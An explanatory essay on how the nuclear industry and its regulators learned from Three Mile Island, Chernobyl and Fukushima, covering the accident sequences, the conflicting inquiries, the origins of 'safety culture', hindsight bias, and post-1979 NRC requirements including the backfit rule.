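# Learning from rare disasters: how nuclear power changed after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

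## The three accidents and why they leave so little to learn from

Nuclear power stations split uranium atoms to make heat, which boils water into steam that drives turbines. Utilities have run them commercially since the 1950s, and three accidents since then have been serious enough to change the industry: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi on Japan's Pacific coast in 2011. After each one, the companies that run reactors and the authorities that license them tried to find out what had gone wrong and prevent a repeat. They had little to work with, because major accidents are so rare that a nuclear engineer can spend a whole career without seeing one, and each has started in a way that the one before gave little reason to expect.

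The operators, mostly electric utilities, run the plants, employ the control-room staff and have primary responsibility for safety. A national regulator licenses the plants, inspects them and can order one to shut down. In the United States this is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) judges that one agency could not reconcile the two duties. Japan moved to separate them only after Fukushima, and a year after that accident disputes between political parties were still delaying the new agency (Blandford and May, 2012, *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*).

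No regulator has authority over all the world's reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the United Nations, publishes safety standards that do not bind its member states. Its 1957 statute also gives it the aim of spreading the peaceful use of atomic energy. Operators also inspect one another, through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in the United States and the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) internationally.

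### Why a reactor needs cooling after it stops

The core of a power reactor consists of long metal tubes full of uranium fuel. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which releases heat and more neutrons that split further atoms. Control rods, which absorb neutrons, slide in to slow or stop this chain reaction. Pumps drive water past the fuel to carry the heat away. In a pressurised water reactor, the type at Three Mile Island, high pressure keeps this water liquid. In a steam generator, it boils a separate loop of water, whose steam turns the turbine. In a boiling water reactor, the type at Fukushima, the water boils in the core and the steam goes straight to the turbine.

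Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds by inserting all the control rods, which is called a scram. But the reactor keeps producing heat, because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and give off heat as they decay, which the rods cannot slow. As a rule of thumb, this decay heat is about 6 per cent of full power in the first second after shutdown, 1 per cent after an hour and a little under half a per cent after a day. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, 1 per cent is 30 megawatts, enough to boil away nearly 50 tonnes of water an hour.

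If nobody replaces that water, its level drops below the top of the fuel. The exposed tubes heat up, and at around 1,200 degrees Celsius their zirconium alloy reacts fast with steam, producing more heat and hydrogen, an explosive gas. The tubes fail and the fuel melts. Engineers call this core damage, and most reactor safety work aims to prevent it. Prevention requires water, pumps, somewhere to put the heat and, in most plants now running, electricity. A plant that has just shut down no longer generates its own electricity, so it draws power from the grid or, if the grid fails, from diesel generators on the site. Losing both is called a station blackout.

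Several barriers separate the fuel from the public. Metal tubes enclose the fuel, a steel vessel and pipes hold the cooling water, and a gas-tight shell called the containment surrounds these and should trap whatever escapes them. Using independent layers, so that one failure does not release radioactivity, is called defence in depth. Blandford and May trace it to chemical engineers from DuPont, who built the wartime plutonium reactor at Hanford in Washington State. The technology was unfamiliar, so they followed the practice of chemical plants and put barriers between the workers and the hazard. Designers size these layers for a design basis, the set of accidents and natural hazards that a plant is required to withstand. A plant's only protection against anything worse is whatever margin its builders happened to leave.

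### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Unit 2 stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Backup feedwater should have taken over, but valves on both backup lines were closed, according to the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), which went out to other plants eight days later. With nothing to carry off the heat, the pressure of the reactor's cooling water rose, and a relief valve opened to let some out. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, while the control room instruments indicated that it had shut. Cooling water escaped through it as steam for more than two hours.

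The operators' next actions made sense given the readings they had. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that no gauge measured the water level over the core, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators relied on the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the vessel. That level was high, so they worried that there was too much water. Emergency pumps had started automatically at 1,000 gallons a minute, and the operators cut the flow to less than 100. They also switched off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate, and about half the core melted. The President's Commission, which investigated the accident for Jimmy Carter, found that the core would have escaped damage, despite the stuck valve, if the operators had not reduced the emergency flow.

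The containment at Three Mile Island held, and Walker and Wellock report that fewer than 20 of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor escaped. The NRC puts the average dose to the two million people nearby at about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Some 144,000 people still left the area over five days, many of them after officials warned that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel might explode. The bubble could not have exploded because it lacked oxygen, but the NRC took days to establish that. Marsh (2023), in *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*, cites a cost of 973 million dollars. Workers did not finish removing the fuel until January 1990.

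### Chernobyl, 1986

Chernobyl's reactors were Soviet RBMKs, in which blocks of graphite slow the neutrons so they can split more uranium, while water flows through separate tubes to carry off the heat. Because the graphite does the slowing, the water affects the chain reaction mainly by absorbing neutrons, and it absorbs fewer when it turns to steam. More steam therefore raises the power, which produces still more steam. *Chernobyl*, a study by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, ranks this dangerous property, called a "positive void coefficient", as the design's most important characteristic. In the reactors at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, the water also slows the neutrons, so losing it weakens the chain reaction.

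On the night of 25 April 1986 the staff of Unit 4 prepared to test whether a turbine, coasting to a stop, could keep some of the cooling pumps turning until the diesel generators started. Shortly after midnight the reactor's power collapsed to 30 megawatts, about 1 per cent of normal, for reasons investigators never settled. The operators withdrew most of the control rods to bring the power part of the way back up. They did not know that this made the steam effect much stronger. The only measurement that could have warned them came from a computer some 50 metres from the control desk. The computer needed 10 to 15 minutes for each calculation and had become unreliable that night.

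At 1:23 a.m. the operators began the test. Four of the eight pumps slowed, less water reached the core, more of it boiled, and power began to climb. Within a minute an operator pressed the emergency shutdown (scram) button. This triggered a second flaw, which the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) describes in detail. A length of graphite hung below each control rod, and when the rod was fully withdrawn, 1.25 metres of water lay below the graphite. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out and raised the reaction in the lower core before the absorbing part of the rod could lower it. Full insertion took 18 seconds, but the reactor was destroyed in about seven. The emergency shutdown may well have turned a dangerous rise in power into an explosion.

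The enclosure around the core could withstand two fuel channels bursting at once. Many more burst, and the steam lifted the 2,000-tonne plate on top of the reactor and tore the remaining channels apart. Radioactive material escaped into the open air for ten days, totalling around 10 billion billion becquerels (atomic decays per second). The Soviet figures that summer, reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, were 31 dead, 203 people with acute radiation sickness and 135,000 evacuated. These figures exclude later cancers, whose number is still disputed. The accident cost hundreds of billions of dollars by some estimates, and Belarus alone has put its losses over thirty years at $235 billion.

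### Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

When a magnitude 9 earthquake struck on the afternoon of 11 March 2011, three of the six reactors at the Fukushima plant were running, and all three scrammed automatically, stopping the chain reaction as designed. The earthquake had cut the lines to the grid, so the diesel generators started, and cooling continued for most of an hour. Then a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the site, which stood 10 metres above the sea around the running reactors. It flooded the generators and much of the electrical switchgear, a good part of which was in basements, and Units 1 to 4 went into station blackout. At Units 1 and 2 the water also knocked out the batteries, so the operators lost their instruments as well as their pumps and eventually wired car batteries to the gauges.

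Decay heat began to melt the core of Unit 1 within hours. Units 2 and 3 had pumps that ran on the reactor's own steam, which kept the fuel covered with water for up to three days. During that time the operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), tried to restore power and to pump in seawater with fire engines, but both cores melted too. Hydrogen from the overheated fuel leaked into the reactor buildings and blew up three of them, wrecking hoses and cables that workers had just laid. Units 5 and 6 survived, largely because a single air-cooled generator on slightly higher ground had stayed dry.

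The containments leaked but did not burst open, and they released roughly a tenth as much radioactive material into the air as Chernobyl did. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness. About 150,000 people left their homes, some for good, and in 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost at 21.5 trillion yen, about 190 billion dollars at the time. Officials and commentators often called the wave a once-in-a-thousand-years event. Blandford and May find the phrase misleading, partly because people had foreseen such a wave and disregarded it, and partly because a thousand years is not long when hundreds of reactors each run for decades.

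### Three accidents in 20,551 reactor-years

Officials grade nuclear events on the International Nuclear Event Scale, which the IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced in 1990. It runs from 1 to 7, and each step stands for roughly a tenfold increase in severity. Three Mile Island is rated 5 because of the damage to its core, since little radioactive material escaped. Chernobyl and Fukushima are both rated 7, the highest grade, although Chernobyl released about ten times as much radioactive material. The ratings are useful for telling the public how bad an event is, but they don't help engineers prevent the next one because they don't identify causes.

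The industry counts its experience in reactor-years, one reactor operating for one year. By mid-January 2026 the world total had reached 20,551, according to the IAEA's database of power reactors, which then listed 415 in operation. The IAEA's *International Status and Prospects for Nuclear Power 2025* (2025) spreads a slightly earlier total over 653 reactors, many of which closed long ago. Operators have learned from all this ordinary running how often pumps fail to start and how fast pipes corrode. But they have only three examples of the kind of accident they most want to avoid, plus a handful of partial fuel melts at early or experimental reactors that did little harm beyond the site.

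Three accidents might be enough to learn from if they were alike, but these involved a pressurised water reactor under American management, a graphite reactor under Soviet management and a set of boiling water reactors under Japanese management. A remedy for one is often no help with another. At Three Mile Island, the operators could have saved the core by not interfering with the emergency pumps. At Fukushima, the operators had almost no working pumps. At Chernobyl, the danger was a runaway chain reaction, and pressing the scram button, the standard response, probably set off the final surge.

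Each accident also began in a way that few people expected. Before 1979, Walker and Wellock write, American regulators and companies expected that a loss of cooling water would most likely begin with a break in a large pipe, but at Three Mile Island it began with a small valve. The chief designer of the RBMK knew about the flaw in the control rods by 1983 and told other plants, but the common view was that the conditions in which it mattered would never arise. Preparing perfectly for a repeat of the last accident would have given a plant better-trained staff and clearer instruments, and so some protection from the next accident, but it would not have given the plant a higher sea wall.

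The cause of even a single accident can be hard to establish. The IAEA's expert group published an account of Chernobyl in September 1986, based largely on what Soviet scientists had said, and had to revise important parts of it six years later. The revised report lists several other weaknesses in the reactor, including pump failure and a burst fuel channel, that could have set off much the same disaster, and it raises the question of whether it really matters which one did. It may not matter for fixing RBMK reactors like Chernobyl's, but it matters a good deal to anyone with a different type of reactor who wants to know which lesson applies, and nobody can run the accident again to find out.

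The long gaps between the accidents also make learning harder. Seven years passed between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and twenty-five between Chernobyl and Fukushima. A control-room trainee in 1979 was at or near retirement by 2011. Over such intervals, people who remember the last accident leave, and a regulator who tightens a rule may wait decades for any sign of whether it helped. Distance has a similar effect, because an operator could always attribute an accident in another country to that country's reactors. The IAEA's foreword to the revised Chernobyl study states that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island, including those about operator training and the study of operating experience, which did not depend on the type of reactor.

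Earlier incidents also provided evidence. Blandford and May found that all three accidents had precursors that did little harm but showed some of the same weaknesses, though often at another plant or in another country. They also found that, when applying lessons, operators more readily adopted measures that made a plant run better, such as standard operating procedures, than measures that required immediate spending to protect against a disaster that might never come, such as flood defences.

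## How an inquiry turns one accident into lessons

After each of the three accidents, a government or an international body appointed people to establish what had happened and recommend changes. These investigators had only one event to work from, and a sample of one is of little statistical use because it doesn't show which features would recur. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) asked how organisations cope with this problem. Their examples include armies that have seldom fought a battle, airlines that have few fatal crashes and power companies that have few nuclear accidents.

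### Getting more out of a single event

One method is to examine more aspects of the event. Three Mile Island is a single data point in a count of accidents, but investigators who reconstruct that morning minute by minute can learn about valves, alarms, training, written procedures and the regulator's habits. In aviation, the Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) also recommends treating a unique event as a detailed story. The method can work because a rare accident can arise from common conditions. A poor control room layout, for example, is present every day, and inspectors can look for it at other plants.

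An organisation can also interpret the same event in several ways. An engineer may see a faulty valve where a psychologist sees a misleading display, and nobody has to choose between them immediately. Finally, an organisation can study what nearly happened or might have happened, which explains the "or fewer" in the title.

March and colleagues judge learning by two standards, reliability and validity. Learning is reliable when members of an organisation come to share a stable account of what happened. It is valid when that account is correct enough to help them predict and control what happens next. Learning can meet one standard without the other, as when everyone agrees on a mistaken explanation, or one engineer has the right explanation but convinces nobody. The standards also conflict. Once people have settled on an account, they have less reason to look for evidence against it, but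 if they keep reopening the question, nobody knows which procedure to follow.

An accident inquiry is under more pressure to reach agreement than to be right. Ministers want a report within months, and plants need one set of instructions. Discovering that the report is wrong may take years of analysis or another accident. Investigators' own habits of thought also affect the inquiry. *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, a review of how people learn from unusual events, lists wishful thinking, reliance on prior beliefs and playing to audiences among the common reactions.

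### Three Mile Island and the "people problems"

Two weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island, President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* appeared in October 1979. The NRC commissioned a separate inquiry from Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer, who reported in January 1980. In *TMI Lessons*, Devanney considers both inquiries factual but doubts that either was fully independent, because both came from the establishment and were cautious about assigning responsibility.

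Before 1979, American reactor safety work had concentrated on equipment, such as whether pipes would hold and pumps would start, but the commission focused on people. It found that the core would have survived if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone. It then investigated why trained operators had cut the flow, rather than simply blaming the four men on shift. The commissioners found unclear procedures, poor training and a control room in which more than 100 alarms went off within minutes, with no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

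Kemeny later recalled one witness in MIT Technology Review. The man ran operator training for a manufacturer and was proud of how much he had improved it in five years. Asked for his most important change, he said he had barred engineers from taking part because they could not make themselves understood. Learning from teachers who did not design reactors might be enough while the plant behaved as the manual described, but the operators at Three Mile Island had to reason about a situation the manual did not cover. Kemeny called what his commission had found "one of the most horrendous 'people problems' we had ever encountered."

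The Kemeny Commission extended its inquiry to the utility's management and then to the regulator, the NRC. It found the NRC so preoccupied with licensing new plants that it had not given overall safety its main attention. One of the NRC's own commissioners still thought the agency was "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The NRC also labeled safety problems that affected several plants "generic", and it could then license an individual plant without solving them. This practice had some logic, since it makes little sense to settle a shared problem separately at each plant, but it also meant that the problems affecting the most reactors could go unsolved the longest.

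Little of this was new to the people concerned. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the various inquiries and concluded in *Three Mile Island* that the NRC had known of many of the deficiencies for some time but had not thought most of them important, given its approach to licensing and design. Earlier GAO reports had identified many of the same problems. The Kemeny Commission's main contribution was therefore to reliability, in March and colleagues' sense of the word. It turned knowledge scattered among inspectors, auditors and engineers into a public account that the NRC could not easily set aside.

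Rogovin's team agreed with most of this but was more reluctant to speak of operator error. The Kemeny Commission had named inappropriate operator action as the main factor that turned an incident into a serious accident, and then listed the factors behind it. Rogovin's team accepted that the operators had made serious mistakes but put more weight on the misleading instruments, the poor procedures and the lack of anyone on the site who could diagnose the problem. It concluded that the industry's main weaknesses were in management, not hardware. Research on aircraft cockpits supports the team's view of operator error. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes studies in which pilots misread instruments and operated the wrong controls in predictable ways. Researchers could trace these errors to the design of the cockpit, so replacing the pilots would not have removed them.

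Both inquiries finished before anyone could look inside the reactor, and both underestimated the damage. Rogovin's team calculated that a large part of the fuel would have begun to melt within another 30 to 60 minutes if the staff had not closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. About half the core had already melted, but engineers learned this only in the mid-1980s, when they lowered cameras into the vessel. The lessons about training and control rooms still held because they did not depend on the state of the fuel. Investigators could check them at any plant by sitting in on a class or counting the alarms.

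The conclusions about attitudes were harder to check. The commissioners had studied one utility, one manufacturer and one regulator, and they extended their criticism to the rest of the industry only to the extent that these three were typical. They also agreed more easily on what had gone wrong than on what to do about it, and no version of a halt to new construction permits won a majority of the twelve commissioners.

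### How the first account of Chernobyl came to be wrong

At the end of August 1986, more than 500 experts from 62 countries met in Vienna to hear Soviet scientists explain the Chernobyl accident. The IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) then wrote up the results in a week. Its *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually known as INSAG-1, attributed the disaster mainly to "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules", made worse by features of the reactor. The group described how steam raised the reactor's power, and it judged the emergency shutdown too slow.

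The group's revised report of 1992, INSAG-7, took many of these violations back. The table compares what the IAEA group reported on each occasion.

| INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|
| Safety procedures forbade continuous running below 700 megawatts of heat. | No such rule existed, though one should have. The claim came from spoken remarks by Soviet experts. |
| The operators broke the rules by running all eight main pumps. | No document forbade it, although the flow through some pumps exceeded the limits. |
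| The operators broke the rules by disconnecting the emergency cooling system. | The chief engineer could authorise this, and did. It had no effect on the accident. |
| The operators blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor. | Procedures required the block at low power. The shutdown might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner. |
| The operators left too few control rods in the core. | This was a real violation, but the operators did not know the main reason why it was dangerous. |

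INSAG, the IAEA group, had relied on a single source, the Soviet delegation. The delegation presented material from a government commission on the causes of the accident. Its leader, Valery Legasov, came from the Kurchatov Institute, which had supervised the science behind the reactor's design. INSAG's members did not have the plant's procedures, so they could not tell whether the operators had broken them. They found the Soviet explanation plausible and, as they admitted in 1992, "made no attempt to generate alternative scenarios". The delegation had also withheld the fact that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the power. INSAG wrote that its first report would certainly have been different if the Soviet experts had revealed this.

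The account also suited most of the people present. *Nuclear Engineering International*, a trade magazine, describes how spokesmen for Western nuclear power, trying to reassure the public at home, stressed the differences between their own reactors and the Soviet design while endorsing the Soviet emphasis on human error. The Soviet Union had reason to defend the other reactors of the same type that it had in service, and Western utilities had reason to blame the accident on conduct they would never permit. Neither side had much to gain from looking further, so they agreed quickly. The IAEA's catalogue describes INSAG-1 as an "agreed report" that Soviet experts and the advisory group prepared jointly.

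INSAG-1 did warn readers that it would be surprising if a report produced so quickly were correct in every detail. But the warning was general, so readers in 1986 had no reason to suspect the control rods more than anything else.

### What corrected it

The correction began when some analysts could not reproduce a power surge as fast as the one the Soviet scientists had described. They were using the Soviet delegation's figures for the reactor's power, the positions of its control rods and the distribution of power through the core just before the accident. These showed that the power was concentrated towards the top and bottom of the core, where the fuel was less used. Extra steam raises the power less in such fuel, so their models produced a slower surge. They looked for a second mechanism and proposed that the control rods had also added to the reaction as they entered the core. With both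 effects in the model, the surge was severe enough.

The idea appeared first in Western analyses, according to the IAEA's safety advisory group, INSAG, and Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at a conference in Vienna in 1987. Two Soviet committees then reviewed the accident again. One of them, led by N. A. Shteynberg for the state body that supervised nuclear safety, found that the plant fell well short of the Soviet standards in force when it was designed. INSAG printed both committees' reports in English as annexes to its revised report, so readers could check its conclusions against the evidence.

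The Soviet delegation had thus supplied the data that let outsiders discover what it had left out. A wrong explanation is much easier to correct when the people who give it also publish the measurements behind it. The correction also depended on the laws that govern a chain reaction being the same everywhere, which let an analyst in another country test the Soviet account without visiting the plant or interviewing anyone. No comparable calculation could have tested the claim that the operators had broken a rule, because checking that required finding the rulebook.

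INSAG-7 still severely criticised the operators for changing the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power level, although they knew that the plant was in a very different condition from the one intended. But it shifted its explanation towards the reactor's design, the poor instruments and the weak regulator. It noted that controlling the reactor at low power could require up to 1,000 manipulations an hour, with the operators relying mainly on experience and intuition.

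The two accounts call for different remedies. If the operators caused the accident by breaking good rules, they needed discipline and better training. But if the rules were missing and the shutdown system was dangerous, even a perfectly disciplined crew might have destroyed the reactor. Soviet engineers seem to have understood this early, since they began modifying the other reactors of this type soon after the accident, while the public account still focused on the staff.

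Even the revised account has critics. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, went to prison for his part in the accident. He later argued in Nuclear Engineering International that INSAG-7 repeated a mistaken claim, that high flow through the pumps had brought the cooling water close to boiling before it entered the core. He said he had explained the error in a letter to the head of the IAEA in 1987. Dyatlov had an obvious interest in the matter, but he also knew the plant far better than most of the people who wrote about it. The main point, that the design was at fault, is now generally accepted. *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, published by the industry's World Nuclear Association, lists a flawed reactor design as the first cause and inadequately trained staff as the second.

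### Where "safety culture" came from

INSAG-1 also introduced the phrase "nuclear safety culture", which has outlasted most of the report's findings. The IAEA group concluded from the operators' apparent rule-breaking that formal procedures were not enough and that plants also needed such a culture. It described this as a process of reinforcement, to go with "the necessary disciplinary measures". The phrase therefore began as part of an answer to a problem with control-room staff, which the group had partly misunderstood.

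In 1991 the group published a separate report on safety culture, INSAG-4, which traced a good safety culture back to a country's laws and the responsibilities they assign. When the group revised its account of the accident a year later, it still blamed a deficient safety culture, but now found it among designers, manufacturers and regulators as well as operators. One of its examples was the emergency cooling system, which the staff had left disconnected for about 11 hours while the reactor ran at half power. This had no effect on the accident, but the group took it as a sign of a lax attitude to protective systems at the plant.

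The concept of safety culture directs attention to habits that no rule covers, such as whether a junior engineer can stop a test without damaging their career. The Kemeny Commission had moved towards a similar idea when it wrote about attitudes. But the concept is also vague. Reason (1997), a psychologist who studied accidents in organisations, conceded that to a hard-headed engineer, many definitions of organisational culture must seem to have "the definitional precision of a cloud". He used a definition centred on shared values and beliefs and how they interact with an organisation's structures. He thought organisations could acquire a safety culture through practical measures, by a process of collective learning.

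A more serious difficulty is that INSAG found a poor safety culture when it believed the operators had broken many rules, and found one again after learning that several of those rules did not exist. It may have been right both times, but investigators can nearly always find slack habits at a plant after a disaster, and they rarely look for the same habits at plants that have run without trouble. A single accident can therefore suggest that culture matters but cannot show how much.

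### Two Japanese inquiries into Fukushima

Japan held two official inquiries into Fukushima, and both delivered their final reports in July 2012. The cabinet appointed an investigation committee led by Yotaro Hatamura, an engineering professor who specialised in studying failures. The Diet, Japan's parliament, set up its own commission led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician and former president of the Science Council of Japan.

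Hatamura announced at the outset that his committee would not pursue anyone's personal liability, and it questioned most witnesses in private. Kurokawa's commission questioned former ministers and company executives in public hearings. These choices affect what investigators can learn. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, points out that organisations often use the same information to discipline people and to find causes, which gives people a reason to withhold it. A struggle over liability can also hide the factors that contributed to an accident. But a private inquiry depends on public trust, and in 2012 few people in Japan were inclined to trust anyone connected with nuclear power.

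The parliamentary commission called the accident a man-made disaster and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The commission found that the utilities knew more than their regulators and used this advantage, along with steady lobbying, to delay or weaken new rules. As an example, it cited a government advisory body that considered in the early 1990s whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power (station blackout) and asked the operators themselves to write the justification for not doing so. The commission also found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. TEPCO still did not take adequate precautions, and the regulator did not require them.

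Hatamura's committee criticised the same organisations but put less stress on collusion and more on mistaken assumptions. It said TEPCO and the regulators had come to believe that a severe accident would not happen in Japan, so they had not planned or trained for one. Separating the regulator from the industry and from the ministry that promotes it would address collusion, but an independent regulator might still hold the same belief.

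They also disagreed about the plant's staff. Hatamura's committee examined particular decisions and found some of them poor. At Unit 1, the staff believed for hours that a backup cooling system was still working after it had stopped. At Unit 3, the operators switched off an emergency pump before securing another way to get water into the reactor. The parliamentary commission attributed such failures to the organisations that had left the staff without suitable training or manuals, rather than to the competence of individuals. Kemeny and Rogovin had faced the same choice about the operators at Three Mile Island.

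The sharpest disagreement was over whether the earthquake had damaged the reactors before the tsunami arrived. Hatamura's committee found no sign that it had disabled the important safety equipment. The parliamentary commission thought that shaking might have caused a small leak in Unit 1's cooling pipes. If the tsunami alone had caused the accident, other plants needed higher seawalls and generators better protected from flooding, but if the earthquake had damaged the pipes, every reactor in Japan might need stronger ones.

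Nobody could settle the question by inspecting the building, because radiation made much of it too dangerous to enter. The commission had planned to visit part of it, but cancelled after a TEPCO official wrongly told its investigators that the area was completely dark. As at Chernobyl, investigators depended on the organisation they were investigating for some of their facts. In 2014 Japan's new regulator reviewed the evidence and accepted the tsunami explanation.

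In his preface to the English edition, Kurokawa also described the disaster as "Made in Japan" and attributed it to national habits such as obedience and a reluctance to question authority. The Japanese edition did not contain this passage. Several commentators objected that a whole culture cannot be held responsible, and that the argument excused the individuals who had made the decisions. The argument also made it easy for foreign operators to dismiss the accident as a Japanese problem. Yet in 1979 the American commission had described a regulator too close to its industry, in a country with a quite different culture.

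### What one accident cannot settle

All these inquiries produced long lists of contributing causes, but none established with much confidence which mattered most. At Three Mile Island a valve stuck, an indicator misled the operators, their training had not prepared them and the regulator had overlooked warning signs. If any one of these had been absent, the core might have survived. But in a single accident all the conditions are present together, so the event alone does not show how much each one contributed. Tamuz writes that investigators may find it hard to tell whether a condition that preceded an accident helped to cause it or was coincidental.

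Engineers can often calculate how much an equipment fault contributed to an accident. At Three Mile Island, an operator took eight minutes to find and open the closed valves on the backup feedwater lines. Engineers worked out that this delay made little difference to the damage, although the closed valves had looked like a disastrous mistake. But no model predicts what TEPCO would have built under a more independent regulator. The inquiries gave great weight to attitudes, culture and collusion, the causes that a single accident can do least to confirm.

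The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the centre of the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi, and it met a tsunami of similar height under the same regulator. It shut down safely, largely because its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it on higher ground. The comparison suggests that weak regulation was not enough to cause the accident by itself, and that decisions within each company made a large difference. The regulator is not cleared by this, since it had allowed both companies' choices of site height. But an inquiry into the accident has little reason to examine a plant like Onagawa that shut down safely.

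Hindsight makes causes look more obvious than they were. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had supposedly ended. Given the same facts, these students rated that ending as more likely than the other students did, and were mostly unaware that knowing it had influenced them. Accident investigators always know what happened, so they pick the few memos and warnings, out of thousands, that pointed to it, and the people who ignored those warnings look reckless.

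INSAG-7 shows how hard it is to avoid hindsight. The Chernobyl operators did not know the full danger of withdrawing nearly all the control rods, yet the IAEA group wrote that awareness of the need to avoid this "should be second nature to any responsible operating staff". The reason was easy to see by 1992, when the report was published. But before the test, the operators had been taught that the number of rods mattered for keeping the power evenly spread, and the people who knew about the more serious danger worked elsewhere.

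## How regulators turned the lessons into requirements

In most countries only the regulator can order a power station to make changes, and none of these inquiries had that power. To act on a finding about misleading instruments or poor training, the regulator first has to turn it into a requirement that a utility can carry out and an inspector can check.

### The action plan after Three Mile Island

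The lesson of the stuck relief valve is the easiest to trace from report to rule. The light on the control panel had gone out when the valve was sent the electrical signal to close, and would have done so even if the valve stayed open. In July 1979 an NRC task force included an indicator of the valve's actual position in its first list of urgent fixes. The agency added the item to its full action plan, NUREG-0660, in May 1980, and to a second document, NUREG-0737, that November. Utilities paid more attention to the second document because it set out which items the NRC's commissioners had approved, what would count as compliance and by what date. Utilities had to fit a sensor to the valve, or one that detected flow in the pipe beyond it, and connect it to an indicator and an alarm in the control room, which an inspector could check in a few minutes.

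Few of the other items were so simple, and the NRC eventually counted more than 300 of them. Each utility had to review its control room for layouts that made mistakes likely and add a single display of the few readings that show the state of the core. It also had to install instruments that the crew at Three Mile Island had lacked, to warn operators when the water around the fuel was close to boiling or running low.

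Utilities also rewrote their emergency procedures. Under the old ones, operators had to identify the accident, such as a broken steam pipe, before they could look up what to do. The new procedures start from symptoms. Operators check whether the chain reaction has stopped, water covers the core and heat is leaving it, and they can act on what they find without knowing what has broken. This was probably the most useful change in the plan, because it helps in accidents that nobody has predicted.

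Each shift also gained a technical adviser with engineering training, whose job was to work out what was happening while the operators ran the controls. Operators spent more time on simulators, and the NRC made their licensing examinations harder. The NRC left many training details to INPO, the industry's own inspection body.

Emergency planning changed most abruptly. Before 1979, the NRC expected detailed plans only for a small zone around each plant, often two or three miles across. A rule of August 1980 required plans to protect people within about 10 miles of a plant from a radioactive cloud, and to keep people from consuming contaminated food and water within about 50 miles. Authorities had to be able to alert people in the inner zone within about 15 minutes, and utilities had to rehearse the plans with state and local governments.

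This gave local governments a power the NRC had not quite intended. In 1983 Suffolk County, on Long Island, concluded that nobody could evacuate the area around the new Shoreham plant in time, and refused to take part in the planning. The utility finished the plant for nearly $6 billion, but it never entered commercial service.

The changes required by the action plan typically cost tens of millions of dollars at a plant already in service. The burden was heavier on the fifty or so reactors that were under construction in 1979 and entered service later, because builders had to tear out and redo finished work while paying high interest on their loans. The new rules account for only part of the industry's financial trouble, and their share is hard to isolate, because construction costs had been rising steeply for a decade before the accident and demand for electricity was growing more slowly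 than utilities had forecast.

Some of the requirements also turned out to have little value. The NRC had made plants install equipment to sample highly radioactive water after an accident, but in 2000 it began letting plants remove the equipment because operators had better ways to judge the state of the core. In 2003 it dropped a requirement for devices that slowly removed hydrogen from the containment and would have been of little use in a severe accident. Blandford and May note that some measures considered after Three Mile Island were general safety improvements that did not address any specific weakness the accident had revealed. The agency had been under pressure to act on everything at once and had no settled way to judge which measures mattered most.

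### The backfit rule

A new requirement for a plant that already has a licence is called a backfit. The backfit rule dates from 1970, but the NRC seldom applied it strictly, and after Three Mile Island the utilities complained of an endless stream of demands. In 1985 the agency adopted a tougher version. Blandford and May quote its central test, that a backfit must bring a "cost-justified substantial increase in protection" of public health and safety or national security. The NRC therefore has to show both that the benefit is substantial and that it justifies the cost, so even a cheap change fails if it improves safety only slightly.

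The NRC does not have to weigh costs, however, when a plant is breaking an existing rule or when a change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, the minimum that the law requires. In 1987 a federal court struck down the 1985 version of the rule because it left room to consider costs even in the second case, and the NRC reissued the rule the following year. No statute defines adequate protection in numbers, so the commissioners have to decide whether a measure is needed to meet this minimum or goes beyond it, and they can consider costs only if it goes beyond it.

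Analysts estimate the benefit of a safety improvement as *B* = Δ*p* × *C* × *A*. Here Δ*p* is the reduction in the yearly chance of an accident, *C* is the cost of an accident, and *A* is the number of years left in the plant's life, scaled down because analysts give less weight to savings further in the future.

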